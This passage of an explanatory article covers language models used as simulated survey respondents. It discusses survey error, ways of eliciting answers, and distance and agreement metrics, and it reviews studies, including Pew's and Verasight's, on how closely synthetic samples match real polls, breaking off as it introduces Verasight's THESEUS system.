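# Language Models Built for Survey Research: What Simulating Respondents Requires and How Existing Models Measure Up

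## What does it mean for a language model to answer a survey?

Synthetic responses are survey answers that a language model generates in place of people's. Researchers also call a set of them a silicon sample. Usually, a researcher gives the model a short description of a person and a survey question with its answer options, then records which option the model returns. Repeating this for hundreds or thousands of descriptions produces a data file like that of an ordinary survey. The idea dates from about 2022 and has since reached the polling industry. Gallup, for instance, began in-depth interviews with about 1,000 of its panel members in fall 2025 and has started testing simulated respondents that draw on those interviews.

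The finished survey data file looks much the same whether people or a model supplied the answers, but the process that produces it differs at almost every step, starting with how respondents enter the sample.

### How a survey estimates opinion

A survey estimates the opinions of a population from the answers of a small part of it. In a probability sample, the survey organisation selects people at random, and every member of the population has a known chance of selection. Pew Research Center, for example, draws US home addresses at random from a list and sends letters to them, so nobody can volunteer. In an opt-in sample, people enrol themselves or respond to online advertisements and emails. Pew Research Center (2026) describes bogus respondents as primarily a threat to opt-in polls. Opt-in samples are relatively cheap, but people's chances of selection are unknown, and statisticians need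 those chances to calculate a margin of error.

Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* (2026) reports that 5,166 of the 5,602 panel members sampled for an August 2026 probability survey responded. For a simple random sample of n people, a share p has a 95% margin of error of 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 1.4 percentage points when p is one half and n is 5,166. Pew publishes 1.6 points because its calculation accounts for the precision lost through weighting. The margin is much larger for small groups, such as the 252 respondents born in 2001 or later, for whom it is 7.5 points.

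Weighting corrects a sample whose make-up differs from the population's. If a group makes up 10% of adults but only 5% of respondents, each respondent from that group counts about double. Pew gives each panellist a starting weight that reflects the chance of recruitment, adjusts the weights until the sample matches outside benchmarks (age, education, race, religion, party and the 2024 vote, among others), and trims the most extreme weights. Weighting matters a lot here because so few people take part. Some 12% of those approached answered the recruitment survey, 74% of them agreed to join the panel, 40% of the joiners were still active by August 2026, and 92% of the members sampled responded, which gives an overall response rate of 3%.

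The margin of error covers the luck of the draw and nothing else. Survey methodologists therefore work with a wider account, total survey error, which adds up everything that can separate an estimate from the truth. Besides sampling error, Rothschild, Buskirk and colleagues (2025), in *Successfully Navigating the Disruption AI will Bring to Survey Research*, list five sources:

- Coverage error arises when the list omits people. Pew's address file covers an estimated 90% to 98% of the population.
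- Nonresponse error arises when those who decline differ from those who answer.
- Measurement error comes from how questions are worded and understood.
- Specification error means that the question misses the concept the researcher had in mind.
- Processing error creeps in afterwards, in coding and cleaning.

Random error shrinks as the number of interviews grows, while bias pushes the estimate in one direction however large the sample is. According to *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of models as survey respondents, a model's error is a bias, so adding synthetic respondents does not reduce it and standard errors computed from a synthetic sample do not include it. The formula above gives a margin of 0.4 points for 60,000 generated answers, but that margin covers only the randomness in the model's own draws. It would be the same even if the model's estimate were ten points away from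 the public's actual answer.

### How a language model is made, and why it matters here

A language model takes some text and computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022) gives the example that after "Can you come", a model might assign "home" a high probability and "bananas" a low one, and changing "come" to "eat" reverses the two. To write a whole answer, the software draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

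The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the stages in which developers build such a model. Pre-training produces a base model, which has learned to predict the text in an enormous collection, much of it from the internet. In post-training, developers turn the base model into something people want to use by training it further on chosen examples and by rewarding outputs that human raters prefer and penalising those they dislike.

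A simulated respondent gets most of its knowledge of opinion from pre-training. If retired farmers and young city-dwellers write differently about vaccines, a model has to learn the difference to predict their text well. But the people who write on the internet are not representative of any country's population, and the training text stops at a fixed date. Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) add in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* that online text records only what people say online, which is just part of what they say, think and do. The training text resembles an opt-in survey sample without recruitment records.

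Anthis and colleagues argue that post-training a model to be more helpful can also make it a worse stand-in for a person, because a good assistant tends to be positive and accommodating in ways that ordinary people are not. The 2025 article by Rothschild and colleagues suggests that such a model might agree with the questioner too often, give too many typical answers, and give too few socially unacceptable ones, which may be exactly what the researcher wants to study. Later experiments have confirmed the loss of variety.

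None of this is a design fault in an assistant, because a general-purpose model is made for many tasks, and its makers did not set out to predict how a population divides over a question. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the profession's main body in the United States, commissioned a task force on AI in survey research. The first premise of its report, *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026), is that AI is a general-purpose technology that nobody designed specifically for surveys. The task force concludes that risk depends less on whether researchers use AI than on where in a survey they use it, how, and with how much oversight.

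### The first silicon samples

Argyle and colleagues (*Political Analysis*, 2023) introduced the field's method and vocabulary. They used GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, before chat assistants. They turned the answers of thousands of real participants in American surveys into first-person backstories ("Politically, I am a strong Republican. Racially, I am white.") and had GPT-3 continue the text.

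Their reasoning deals directly with the unrepresentative internet. Write V for a vote and B for a backstory. A model's overall probability of a vote, P(V), is skewed because its training text contains the wrong mix of backstories. Suppose, though, that the model has P(V | B) about right, the probability of the vote given a particular backstory. A researcher can then take the correct mix of backstories from a representative survey and average over it:

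P(V) = Σ P(V | B) × P(B)

Argyle and colleagues called this silicon sampling. It assumes algorithmic fidelity, their term for the degree to which relationships between ideas, attitudes and social circumstances in the model mirror those in human groups. They proposed four criteria for algorithmic fidelity: readers should be unable to tell generated answers from human ones; readers should be able to infer the backstory from the answer; the answer should follow naturally from the backstory; and the generated data should show the same relationships among ideas, demographics and behaviour as human data. The paper set no numerical threshold for any of these criteria.

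Its best-known test concerned presidential votes. For 2016, GPT-3's average probability of a Trump vote was 0.432, against 0.477 among respondents to the American National Election Studies. For 2020 it was 0.472 against 0.412. The paper describes these differences as relatively small, though the model was 4.5 points too low in 2016 and 6 points too high in 2020. The model's vote matched the individual respondent's in 85% to 89% of cases, but the backstories included party and ideology, which strongly predict how an American votes. Among independents in 2020 the match was 53%, about the same as random guessing. Rothschild and colleagues, writing for AAPOR, recount contrary findings that soon followed, including that generated answers varied far less than people's and changed with the prompt and the model version.

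### Three ways to get an answer

"The model's answer" can mean at least three different quantities. A question from *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) can illustrate all three: "How much do you trust vaccines?", with the options "a lot", "somewhat", "not much" and "not at all". In each case, the goal is to estimate the response distribution, which is the share of a population that chooses each option.

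The most common way to have a language model answer a survey is the persona prompt. The researcher writes a description such as "You are a 40-year-old Hispanic man", adds the question, and asks the model to choose one option. If 100 personas, in proportions that match the adult population, produce 85 answers of "a lot", 13 of "somewhat", 2 of "not much" and none of "not at all", the estimated shares are 85%, 13%, 2% and 0%. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) uses the same calculation. The share for option x is (1/N) Σ 1{answer of persona j = x}, where N is the number of personas and 1{...} equals 1 if persona j chose x and 0 otherwise.

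Most researchers put each question to each persona in a fresh session, partly to stop earlier answers from influencing later ones. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (Lam, Voo and Ma, 2026) found this approach in 66 of the 75 preprints it reviewed. It then compared the approach with giving a persona the whole questionnaire in a single prompt, using GPT-5.4 and the profiles of 2,012 Singaporean respondents, each simulated 30 times. The single prompt took 3 seconds per simulated respondent instead of 20, cost $302 in total instead of $604, and matched the human data at least as well. Both methods understated how much Singaporeans disagree.

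A second method reads the option probabilities directly instead of sampling answers. The researcher labels the options A to D and records the probability the model gives each letter as its next token. If these are 0.66, 0.12, 0.015 and 0.005, they add up to only 0.80, because the model also gives some probability to words like "My", which could begin a full sentence. Dividing each figure by 0.80 gives 82.5%, 15%, 1.9% and 0.6%. When the options are names, several tokens may stand for the same name, so researchers add their probabilities together. Argyle and colleagues pooled "Donald", "donald" and similar tokens this way for their vote estimates.

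This requires access to token probabilities, which are restricted or unavailable for many leading models, as *Adaptive Querying with AI Persona Priors* (2026) notes. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) points out that providers that do supply them may return only those of the most likely tokens (the top 20 for OpenAI), so an unlikely answer option can be missing altogether.

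The third way is to ask the model for the percentages directly. It writes out a distribution, which in the example is 70%, 20%, 5% and 5%. Researchers may repeat the request a few times and average the replies, rescaling any that don't add up to 100. They can ask about a group, such as Democrats, or the whole population, and they don't need personas.

A persona's answer imitates one person, an option probability measures how likely a particular next token is under the model, and a stated percentage is a claim about a population. These often disagree. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) compared repeated single choices with stated percentages from the same Llama model, on the destinations of air travellers. The single choices were concentrated on very few airports, while the stated percentages were spread over many.

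*Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) compares which method of getting answers from a model comes closest to real people's answers, using opinion questions and book ratings. It scores each method by total variation distance, the share of answers that would have to move to another option for the model's distribution to match the human one. It also tests a variant in which the model writes 30 answers in a row on behalf of a group.

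| Model | Option probabilities | 30 answers in a row | Stated percentages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.550 | 0.278 | 0.229 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.455 | 0.318 | 0.291 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.495 | 0.328 | 0.244 |

The raw option probabilities did worse than giving every option an equal share, which scores 0.363, partly because the models were overconfident. A standard correction that flattens the probabilities improved GPT-4's score to 0.273 but barely helped Llama.

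Asking a model to estimate the percentage of people choosing each answer also matches real survey results more closely than prompting it with personas. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) had GPT-4o answer 100 Pew questions, using 100 personas for each, and got a distance of 0.46 from the real results. Drawing the personas from the people who had answered each question made no significant difference (0.48). Asking for the percentages once per question gave a distance of 0.22.

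The model may have read Pew's published percentages and be repeating them, but that probably doesn't explain all of the advantage. Ahnert and colleagues generated 32 million answers with ten openly available models and had each persona state the percentage chance that it would choose each answer, which no pollster publishes. Averaged over groups, these percentages matched human distributions best on every survey they tried, including one on the 2025 German election, whose results were unlikely to be in the training data.

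A single request for the population's percentages, however, produces no individual respondents, so a researcher can't cross-tabulate the answers to see whether the people who distrust vaccines also distrust banks. That requires individual records, and therefore personas, which have larger errors. All three comparisons also used models that are now well behind the best.

### What the answers are for

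How much such errors matter depends on the job. The AAPOR task force distinguishes three uses of synthetic responses, in rising order of risk.

The mildest use is testing a questionnaire before it goes to people. A model can fill in the form hundreds of times and expose a broken skip pattern, an ambiguous question or a combination of answers that leads to a dead end. Errors at this stage do little harm because people will still take the survey. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) reports that most proposals in marketing research also concern early stages, such as pretests and pilot studies. Plausible answers are enough to find a broken skip pattern, but planning a sample size requires a realistic spread of answers. *Probable but Not Valid* advises against using generated answers for that purpose.

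Using a language model to fill gaps in real data is more consequential. Survey statisticians already estimate answers that nobody gave, for example by modelling small groups from larger ones and from census totals. The task force accepts that the two practices are similar, but objects that a prompted language model extrapolates in ways nobody can inspect, whereas statisticians state the assumptions of a conventional model. The danger is greater for groups with few or no human respondents, which is also where researchers are most tempted to use a language model.

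In the most extreme case, some vendors sell "samples" that contain no people. Rothschild and colleagues prefer the term "synthetic responses" because nobody has been sampled. They place the practice essentially outside total survey error, a framework built around the human respondent. *Probable but Not Valid* applies the framework and classifies the model's error as bias. The two positions are close, because even if the error counts as bias, nobody can measure its size without human answers to the same question. Replacing people also saves less money than it seems to, since online panels are already inexpensive and the task force suspects that models are least accurate for the populations that cost the most to reach.

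Replacing respondents with a model also raises the question of whether generated answers are public opinion at all, which better accuracy would not settle. The task force describes these answers as a model-based approximation of what a person might say, whereas a survey observes what a person did say. It reports no consensus on when, if ever, one can replace the other. *Public Opinion in the Age of AI* (2026) goes further and warns of "epistemic collapse", in which opinion research loses its connection to the people it claims to represent. Weighting arguably makes every published poll partly a model too, especially with a 3% response rate, but it only changes how much each person's answer counts. The answers still come from people and can differ from what the pollster expected.

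## What would survey researchers need from such a model, and how is each need measured?

Survey researchers ask a few ordinary things of a poll: the sample should resemble the population, the questionnaire should stay the same, and the margin of error should be honest. Synthetic responses involve no sample and no fieldwork, so these standards have to become properties of the model. They come to seven requirements:

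- Representativeness: the answers match the target population and each group within it.
- Calibrated response distributions: when the model puts an option at 30%, about 30% of real people choose it. (Survey statisticians also use "calibration" for adjusting weights to population totals, which is something else.)
- Realistic variety: simulated answers differ from one another as much as people's do, and include "don't know" about as often.
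- Correct relations between answers: if people who distrust vaccines also tend to distrust banks, the simulated ones do too, and to the same degree.
- Currency: the answers reflect opinion at the time of the survey, even if the training text is older.
- A stable and documented model: the same procedure gives the same estimates next month, and other researchers can find out what the procedure was.
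- A statement of error that can be trusted: the researcher knows how far off an estimate is likely to be.

Few uses need all seven, and testing a questionnaire needs little beyond variety. A researcher who wants a single headline percentage needs representativeness, calibration, currency and a known error, but can ignore correlations, which matter for regressions, cross-tabulations and market segments. A tracking poll depends heavily on stability, because a change in the model would look just like a change in public opinion.

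Accuracy about individuals is missing from the list because a survey of the public rarely needs it. If a model swaps the answers of two people with the same profile, no published percentage changes. Individual accuracy is necessary when a model answers a question that a real respondent skipped, or when each row of a data file is supposed to describe a real person. Rothschild and colleagues make the same distinction in their report for AAPOR, which calls for accurate distributions when totals are published and accuracy on each respondent and question when individual records are released.

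The task force also offers four criteria for judging any use of AI in a survey. The first is validity, which is whether the tool does the intended task at all. A model fails this criterion if it picks options that don't exist, refuses far too often, comments on the question instead of answering it, or produces impossible combinations of answers. If a model fills in party identification for a sample of US adults, the result should split about evenly between the parties and lean Democratic among women, younger people and minorities, as it does in other surveys.

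Performance is how well the tool does the task, judged by a measure and threshold the researcher sets in advance. Sensitivity is whether conclusions change when the researcher makes small, reasonable changes to the prompt, the inputs or the model. Reliability is whether the same procedure gives the same estimates when repeated.

The task force sets no pass marks and leaves the choice of performance measure to the researcher. That choice matters because performance covers the first four requirements, and no single number measures all four.

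### The distance between two sets of shares

Take a question with three ordered options, "a lot", "some" and "none", on which people split 60/30/10. Total variation distance adds up the gaps between the real shares p and the simulated shares q, and halves the sum:

TVD = ½ Σ |p − q|

A model that always gives the majority answer produces 100/0/0, so its distance is ½ (0.40 + 0.30 + 0.10) = 0.40. A model that draws answers at random from the true shares has a distance of zero, apart from sampling error.

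Is 0.40 bad? Giving each option an equal share scores 0.27 on this question, so the majority-answer model does worse than a guess that uses no information. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, built this comparison into their score:

S = 100 × (1 − TVD of the model / TVD of equal shares)

A perfect match scores 100, a prediction that gives every answer an equal share scores 0, and the majority-answer model scores −50. Using each question's own figure as the divisor would mean dividing by zero when people split evenly, so Hu and colleagues use the average for the whole dataset.

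A real sample would also be some distance from the true shares. On the 60/30/10 question, 100 randomly chosen people would miss them by about 0.05 on average, and 1,000 people by about 0.016. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (Bang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses this comparison to express a model's worth in respondents, meaning the number of randomly chosen people whose average error equals the model's. The published poll that serves as the truth has sampling error too, so some of the measured distance comes from the poll's error rather than the model's. Bang and colleagues subtracted that part where they knew the sample sizes of a weekly poll and its subgroups.

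Total variation distance ignores the order of the options. Consider two models, one giving 40/50/10 and the other 40/30/30. Each has 20% of its answers in the wrong place and a distance of 0.20. But the first has moved people from "a lot" to "some", and the second has moved them all the way to "none". Wasserstein distance separates the two because it multiplies each misplaced share by the number of steps it has to travel. For options one step apart, it is the sum of the gaps between cumulative shares:

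W = Σ |F(k) − G(k)|, for k = 1 to K − 1

Here F(k) is the real share choosing option k or any option before it, G(k) is the corresponding simulated share, and K is the number of options. The real cumulative shares are 0.60 and 0.90. The first model has 0.40 and 0.90, which gives W = 0.20, and the second has 0.40 and 0.70, which gives W = 0.40.

Longer scales allow larger distances, so researchers usually divide the distance by K − 1, its largest possible value. *ChronoCulture* (2026), a benchmark of cultural attitudes over time, uses this version, which gives the two models here 0.10 and 0.20. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) subtracts the result from 1 so that higher is better, and the models then score 0.90 and 0.80.

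The choice between the two distances can change whether a model appears to beat equal shares. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) had three base models answer 59 Pew questions on economics, for the public as a whole and for six groups. The models beat equal shares in 20 of 21 comparisons by Wasserstein distance, but in only 11 by total variation distance, because they put answers near the right option more often than on it. When the answer options have no order, as with which party someone voted for, only total variation distance makes sense.

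### What individual accuracy shows

Scoring the two simple models on individuals reverses their ranking. The model that always gives the majority answer is right for 60% of people, while the model that draws from the true shares is right for 0.60² + 0.30² + 0.10² = 46%, even though its distribution is perfect.

Neither model uses any information about the person, so the 14-point gap doesn't reflect any skill. A better measure is weighted kappa, which compares the size of the errors with what unrelated predictions would produce. With the usual squared weights it is

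κ = 1 − MSE / D

MSE is the mean squared difference between predicted and real answers. D is the variance of the real answers, plus the variance of the predictions, plus the squared gap between their means. With the options numbered 1 to 3, MSE and D are both 0.70 for the majority-answer model and both 0.90 for the random one, so each model scores zero, as it should.

The same conflict would arise with a better model, unless it could predict everyone perfectly. Suppose the profiles a researcher supplies explain 20% of the variance in people's answers. The prediction with the smallest squared error is the average answer of people with the same profile, and those averages have only 20% of the real variance. The ratio of simulated to real variance, a common measure of variety, is then 0.20 when it should be 1. Adding random variation would raise the ratio to 1, but it would also increase the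 errors for individuals.

Having the model give probabilities for each person instead of one answer partly solves this problem. Researchers can then use a proper scoring rule, a score that is best on average when the stated probabilities are the true ones. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the probabilities and the actual answer, counted as 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the rest. In the example, stating 60/30/10 for everyone gives an average of 0.54, while certainty about the majority answer gives 0.80 (lower is better). Log-loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual answer, averages 0.90 for the true shares and is infinite for the certain model. Researchers can also use the same probabilities to make a best guess for each person, or draw answers from them at random to create a data file with a realistic spread.

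Any score needs to be compared with that of a method simpler than a language model. Otherwise, a model that predicts no better than basic demographics could seem to have insight into individuals. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 for the probability of each answer to ten questions from the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running survey of US adults. The answer it rated most probable matched the respondent's real answer 58.9% of the time. A lookup table of the most common answer among people with similar demographics did equally well, and a logistic regression on the same demographics reached 62.2%.

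Pooling many questions can mislead in a similar way. A model's predictions will correlate with real answers even if it has learned only that most people like their doctors and few like their landlords. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) therefore tests whether predictions track how each person's answer differs from the average answer to that question. Across four datasets, the predictions tracked the averages but were only weakly associated with these individual differences.

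### When better agreement makes the distribution worse

The conflict also appears when researchers tune a prompt. In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, Huang and Lee (2026) used GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash to predict how 340 respondents to the 2022 GSS answered two questions: whether vaccines are safe (five options), and how much confidence they had in the federal government to ensure the safety of COVID-19 vaccines (three options). The models received each person's sex, age, education, income, religion and party identification.

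Huang and Lee wrote six prompts. These placed party identification first, in the middle or last, and were written either casually ("You are a 45 years old male") or as a formal survey record with labelled fields. They ran each prompt three times per person and kept the most common answer. They then made four comparisons between prompts for each of three models on each of two questions, which gave 24 contrasts.

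Weighted kappa rose in 23 of the 24, and seven of the rises remained significant after correction for multiple testing. Wasserstein distance changed clearly in 17 contrasts, and in 15 of them the distribution moved closer to the real answers. Both exceptions were for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the confidence question. Averaged over the three positions of party identification, the formal style raised its kappa by 0.046 but also increased its distance by 0.036 (95% interval 0.008 to 0.066). With party identification last, the formal style reduced the distance by 0.074 for GPT-5.4-mini and by 0.088 for Gemini 3 Flash.

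Part of the explanation is that kappa can rise either because errors shrink or because D grows. In the averaged comparison, Sonnet's mean squared error rose slightly, by 0.017, so its higher kappa came entirely from the spread and mean of its predictions. The same was true of eight of the 23 rises in kappa. Some of this conflict is therefore a weakness of kappa, and mean absolute error (the average gap in scale points between prediction and answer) is worth reporting with it.

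But the conflict is only partly an artefact. With party identification last, the formal style lowered Sonnet's mean absolute error by 0.044 but increased its distance from the real distribution by 0.038, though both changes narrowly missed significance after correction. Because the effects are small, the sample is small and unweighted, and Huang and Lee chose their contrasts after a first look at the results, this doesn't establish a general trade-off between individual agreement and matching the distribution. It does show that a researcher who picks a prompt for its individual agreement has to check the distribution separately for each model.

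The same data show why researchers need more than one measure of variety. On vaccine safety, the variance ratio was 0.26 for GPT-5.4-mini, 0.91 for Gemini 3 Flash and 1.64 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Gemini gave a single option for 63% of its predictions, even though its ratio was close to the ideal of 1. Among the respondents, 26% neither agreed nor disagreed that vaccines are safe, but Sonnet gave that answer for 5%, Gemini for 1% and GPT-5.4-mini for none.

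Huang and Lee suggest that many people choose the neutral option because they have no opinion, whereas a model infers a position from the profile. They cite another comparison in which people answered "not sure" 16% of the time and synthetic respondents 4%. The usual distance measures can miss this failure completely. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* leaves refusals out of its scale, and Grief-Albert and colleagues drop them and rescale the remaining shares. Excluding such answers is understandable, because "don't know" has no natural place between "a lot" and "none", but the share of non-answers then needs to be reported separately.

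### Groups and the relations between answers

A model can estimate overall support correctly and still make large errors about groups. Suppose two groups of equal size support a policy at 80% and 40%, so that overall support is 60%. A model that estimates 60% support in both groups gets the total right, and so does one that estimates 100% and 20%.

Chen and colleagues measure such errors with η² (eta-squared), the share of all variation in answers that lies between groups. It is 0.17 for the real groups in this example, 0 for the first model and 0.67 for the second. Their stereotyping index is the model's η² minus the human η², which gives −0.17 for the first model and +0.50 for the second. They found exaggeration far more often than flattening. For example, political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to about 67% in the simulated answers.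 Representativeness therefore has to be measured for each group separately, because an average can hide a large error in a small group. If a model's distance is 0.05 for 90% of the population and 0.35 for the remaining 10%, the weighted average is only 0.08.

*Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) measures how well simulated data reproduce the relations between questions. It computes the correlation between every pair of questions in the human data and in the simulated data, then compares the two lists of correlations. A high correlation between the lists means that the same pairs of questions go together in both datasets, and a low root mean squared error means that the correlations are similar in strength.

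They applied this to 193 questions from the World Values Survey and ten groups, such as Germans, women and conservatives. A model trained further on Reddit posts from each group came closer to the real shares than persona prompts did. Persona prompts came slightly closer to the real correlations, but neither method reproduced them well. These correlations were between the averages of only ten groups, so they show which views go together across groups but are weak evidence of which views one person holds together.

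Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, work with individual records and divide the quality of a simulation into three parts:

- Structural fidelity: do the characteristics that predict people's answers also predict the simulated ones, in the same direction and as strongly?
- Marginal fidelity: do the simulated answers have the same distribution as the real ones?
- Individual fidelity: does each simulated respondent resemble the real person behind the profile?

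Choi and colleagues used data from a 2020 survey in South Korea, in which 1,466 people rated the accuracy of 18 true and 18 false claims about COVID-19. Each person's score was their average rating of the true claims minus their average rating of the false ones. The researchers set aside 74 respondents as a pilot sample and used six methods to predict the scores of the other 1,392.

For the structural part, they took 12 characteristics, such as age, education and open-mindedness, and correlated each with the score, first in the real data and then in the simulated data. Lin's concordance coefficient compares the two sets of correlations, x and y:

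ρ = 2 Cov(x, y) / (Var(x) + Var(y) + (mean of x − mean of y)²)

It equals 1 only if every pair is identical. (This is the weighted kappa formula, rearranged and applied to correlations instead of answers.) They repeated the comparison with regression coefficients, which show the effect of each characteristic with the others held constant. They measured the marginal part with the Wasserstein distance between the real and simulated scores, and the individual part with the correlation and the mean absolute error across people.

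| Method | Structural (higher is better) | Marginal (lower is better) | Individual correlation (higher is better) | Individual error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona prompt, all claims at once | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.12 | 0.79 |
| Persona prompt, one claim at a time | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.58 |
| Pilot examples in prompt, all claims at once | 0.51 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| Pilot examples in prompt, one claim at a time | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.58 |
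| Fine-tuned on pilot, writes its answers | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.17 | 0.75 |
| Fine-tuned on pilot, with a layer that selects an option | 0.85 | 0.17 | 0.37 | 0.61 |

Adding five pilot respondents to the all-at-once prompt cut the marginal distance from 0.72 to 0.23, the second-best result, but the resulting method had the worst structural score of the six. A researcher who looked only at distributions would have chosen it over the one-at-a-time persona prompt, which was much better at identifying what kind of person believes false claims. The last method in the table led on every measure except individual error, where it was close behind, so a method can do well on one kind of fidelity without giving up another. These results come from one survey with one draw of 74 people, and even the best individual correlation, 0.37, is modest.

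### Currency, stability and known error

The cleanest test of whether a model is up to date uses questions that pollsters asked after its training ended, because it cannot have memorised the results. Bang and colleagues collected 250 such questions from polls that nine pollsters conducted between 1 October and 6 November 2026. *ChronoCulture* instead prompts the model for the same distribution in an earlier year, in a later year, and with no year given. Both tests are useful because a model can be nearly right about the present and still miss a trend. If support rises from 50% to 60% and the model gives 58% both times, it is only two points off in the later year but misses the whole change.

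Survey researchers need a model's answers to be stable, both when a prompt is repeated and over time. Huang and Lee sent each profile to the models ten times with the same prompt and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when all answers match. On vaccine safety, alpha was 0.97 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.60 for GPT-5.4-mini. One to two months after the main experiment, they ran the prompt again under the same model names. The distance from the real distribution had fallen by 0.085 for GPT-5.4-mini and risen by 0.044 for Sonnet. They could not tell whether these changes came from updates by the providers or from variation between runs.

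Perfect agreement between runs isn't always desirable. A persona such as "a 40-year-old Hispanic man" represents many people, and if it gives the same answer every time, the variety among them is lost. The estimated share of people choosing each answer should stay the same across runs, which is also how the AAPOR task force defines reliability.

Stability also conflicts with keeping the model up to date. A frozen model gives repeatable results, but its knowledge of public opinion becomes outdated. Updating the model may shift a trend line for reasons unrelated to public opinion. Researchers can at least measure the size of that shift by running a fixed set of reference questions on both the old and new versions.

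A reliable estimate of error is the hardest requirement to meet, because a model that is accurate on average can still be far off on the next question. For the best model that Bang and colleagues tested, the tenth of questions it predicted worst accounted for half of the total squared error. The natural way to check error estimates is to measure coverage, meaning that 95% intervals should contain the true value for about 95% of questions.

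Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, report two other quantities. Relative bias is the gap between the estimate and the truth as a percentage of the truth. It needs care with rating scales, since an error of 0.1 is 6.7% of a mean of 1.5, but becomes 20% if the researcher numbers the same options from 0 instead of 1. The gain in effective sample size is

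100 × (variance using human answers alone / variance using the combined method − 1)

A gain of 50% means the same precision as collecting 50% more human answers would give. The gain measures only precision, so a biased method can score well on it.

Each of these checks requires human answers, and so does improving the model. Choi and colleagues had trouble using their 74 pilot respondents for both. A fine-tuned model that has memorised the pilot answers reproduces them almost perfectly, so comparing the two reveals no error to correct, even if the model is far off for everyone else. The researcher has to keep some answers out of training, which leaves fewer for the model to learn from. Krsteski and colleagues tested how best to divide a fixed number of human answers between training the model and correcting its estimates, and found that most should go to correction.

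## How closely do general-purpose models match real survey results, and for whom do they fail?

General-purpose models can come within about two percentage points of a real poll on questions that pollsters ask constantly, such as whether Americans approve of their president. On less familiar questions, they can miss by more than ten points, and their estimates for groups within the population are usually less accurate than their national totals. Most of this evidence comes from Pew Research Center and the company Verasight, which both conduct their own surveys of people. Some results in favour of synthetic responses are impressive, but several of them concern something other than the share of the public that holds an opinion.

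### Pew's test of digital twins

In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Pew, September 2026), Smith and colleagues tested whether AI-generated answers can duplicate the results of high-quality opinion polls. They used digital twins, models that receive profile information about a real person and answer new questions in that person's place. They concluded that synthetic surveys estimate the public mood poorly. The estimates were especially error-prone for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults, and the results varied by AI model.

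*How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026), a Pew chapter on accuracy, reports that simulated respondents tended to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and to make some answers look nearly universal.

A model can make both errors if it gives each simulated person the most likely answer for their party. Suppose 70% of Democrats and 35% of Republicans support a policy. The model's results would show 100% support among Democrats and 0% among Republicans, widening the gap from 35 points to 100. On another question, where 70% of each party agrees, the results would show that everyone agrees.

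Pew has a stake here because it polls people and says it believes that speaking to the public is essential to measuring public opinion, but its findings match earlier work by others. Pew's May 2026 Q&A on polling had already summarised studies in which AI-generated estimates stereotyped groups, represented Republicans less well and understated disagreement.

### Familiar and unfamiliar questions

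Verasight sells surveys of people to universities, media organisations and businesses, so it has a commercial reason to find that models can't replace human respondents. Its reports are still useful because they describe the methods in detail and include results where the models did well.

The first report, Morris's *Your Polls On ChatGPT* (2025), found average errors from 4 to 23 percentage points, depending on the model. Verasight built persona prompts from the demographic traits and party of 1,500 of its own respondents. GPT-4o-mini's estimate of Donald Trump's approval was off by about four points, which is tolerable, but the model wrongly predicted approval for about 20% of the people who disapproved of him. It also got the leading answer wrong on a question about limiting local zoning rules to allow more homes, and almost none of its simulated respondents said "don't know".

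Verasight then used the newer GPT-5, gave it each person's voting history and view of Trump's tariffs, and asked it to reason step by step. Estimates of the vote for Congress improved, but those of Trump's approval got worse. Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report II* records an error of 11.3 points on immigration.

Accurate information about a person can make a language model's prediction worse because the model may give that information the wrong weight. In an ordinary regression, the data determine how much weight each characteristic gets, so a useless one gets almost none. A language model has no such data for the question at hand. The weight it gives a person's view of tariffs, for example, depends on associations in its training text, which may be much stronger or weaker than those among real people.

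General-purpose models match real survey answers more closely on politics than on other topics. *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* (Morris, Leff and Enns, 2026) summarises a test in which GPT-5.2 simulated 2,000 respondents on 52 questions about health care, education, technology, politics and other topics. The average error across 305 answer options was 14.5 percentage points. This understates how far apart the simulated and real answers were, because it is an average per option. With about six options per question, the errors add up to 85 points per question, and half of that is the total variation distance, 0.43. Jang and colleagues found a similar distance, 0.46, when they gave personas to the much older GPT-4o.

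Some of the error comes from answers that the model almost never gives. In December 2025, Verasight invited pollsters and market researchers to submit questions for a survey of 2,000 US adults. The charts in Verasight's *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?* mark options that more than 5% of people chose but the model almost never did. In market research, such an option might be a small brand or an unusual reason for buying something, and a client relying on the model would never learn that people chose it.

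### The strongest version Verasight could build

For its fourth experiment, Verasight tried to give the method its best chance. Morris and colleagues called the resulting system THESEUS. It works in five steps:

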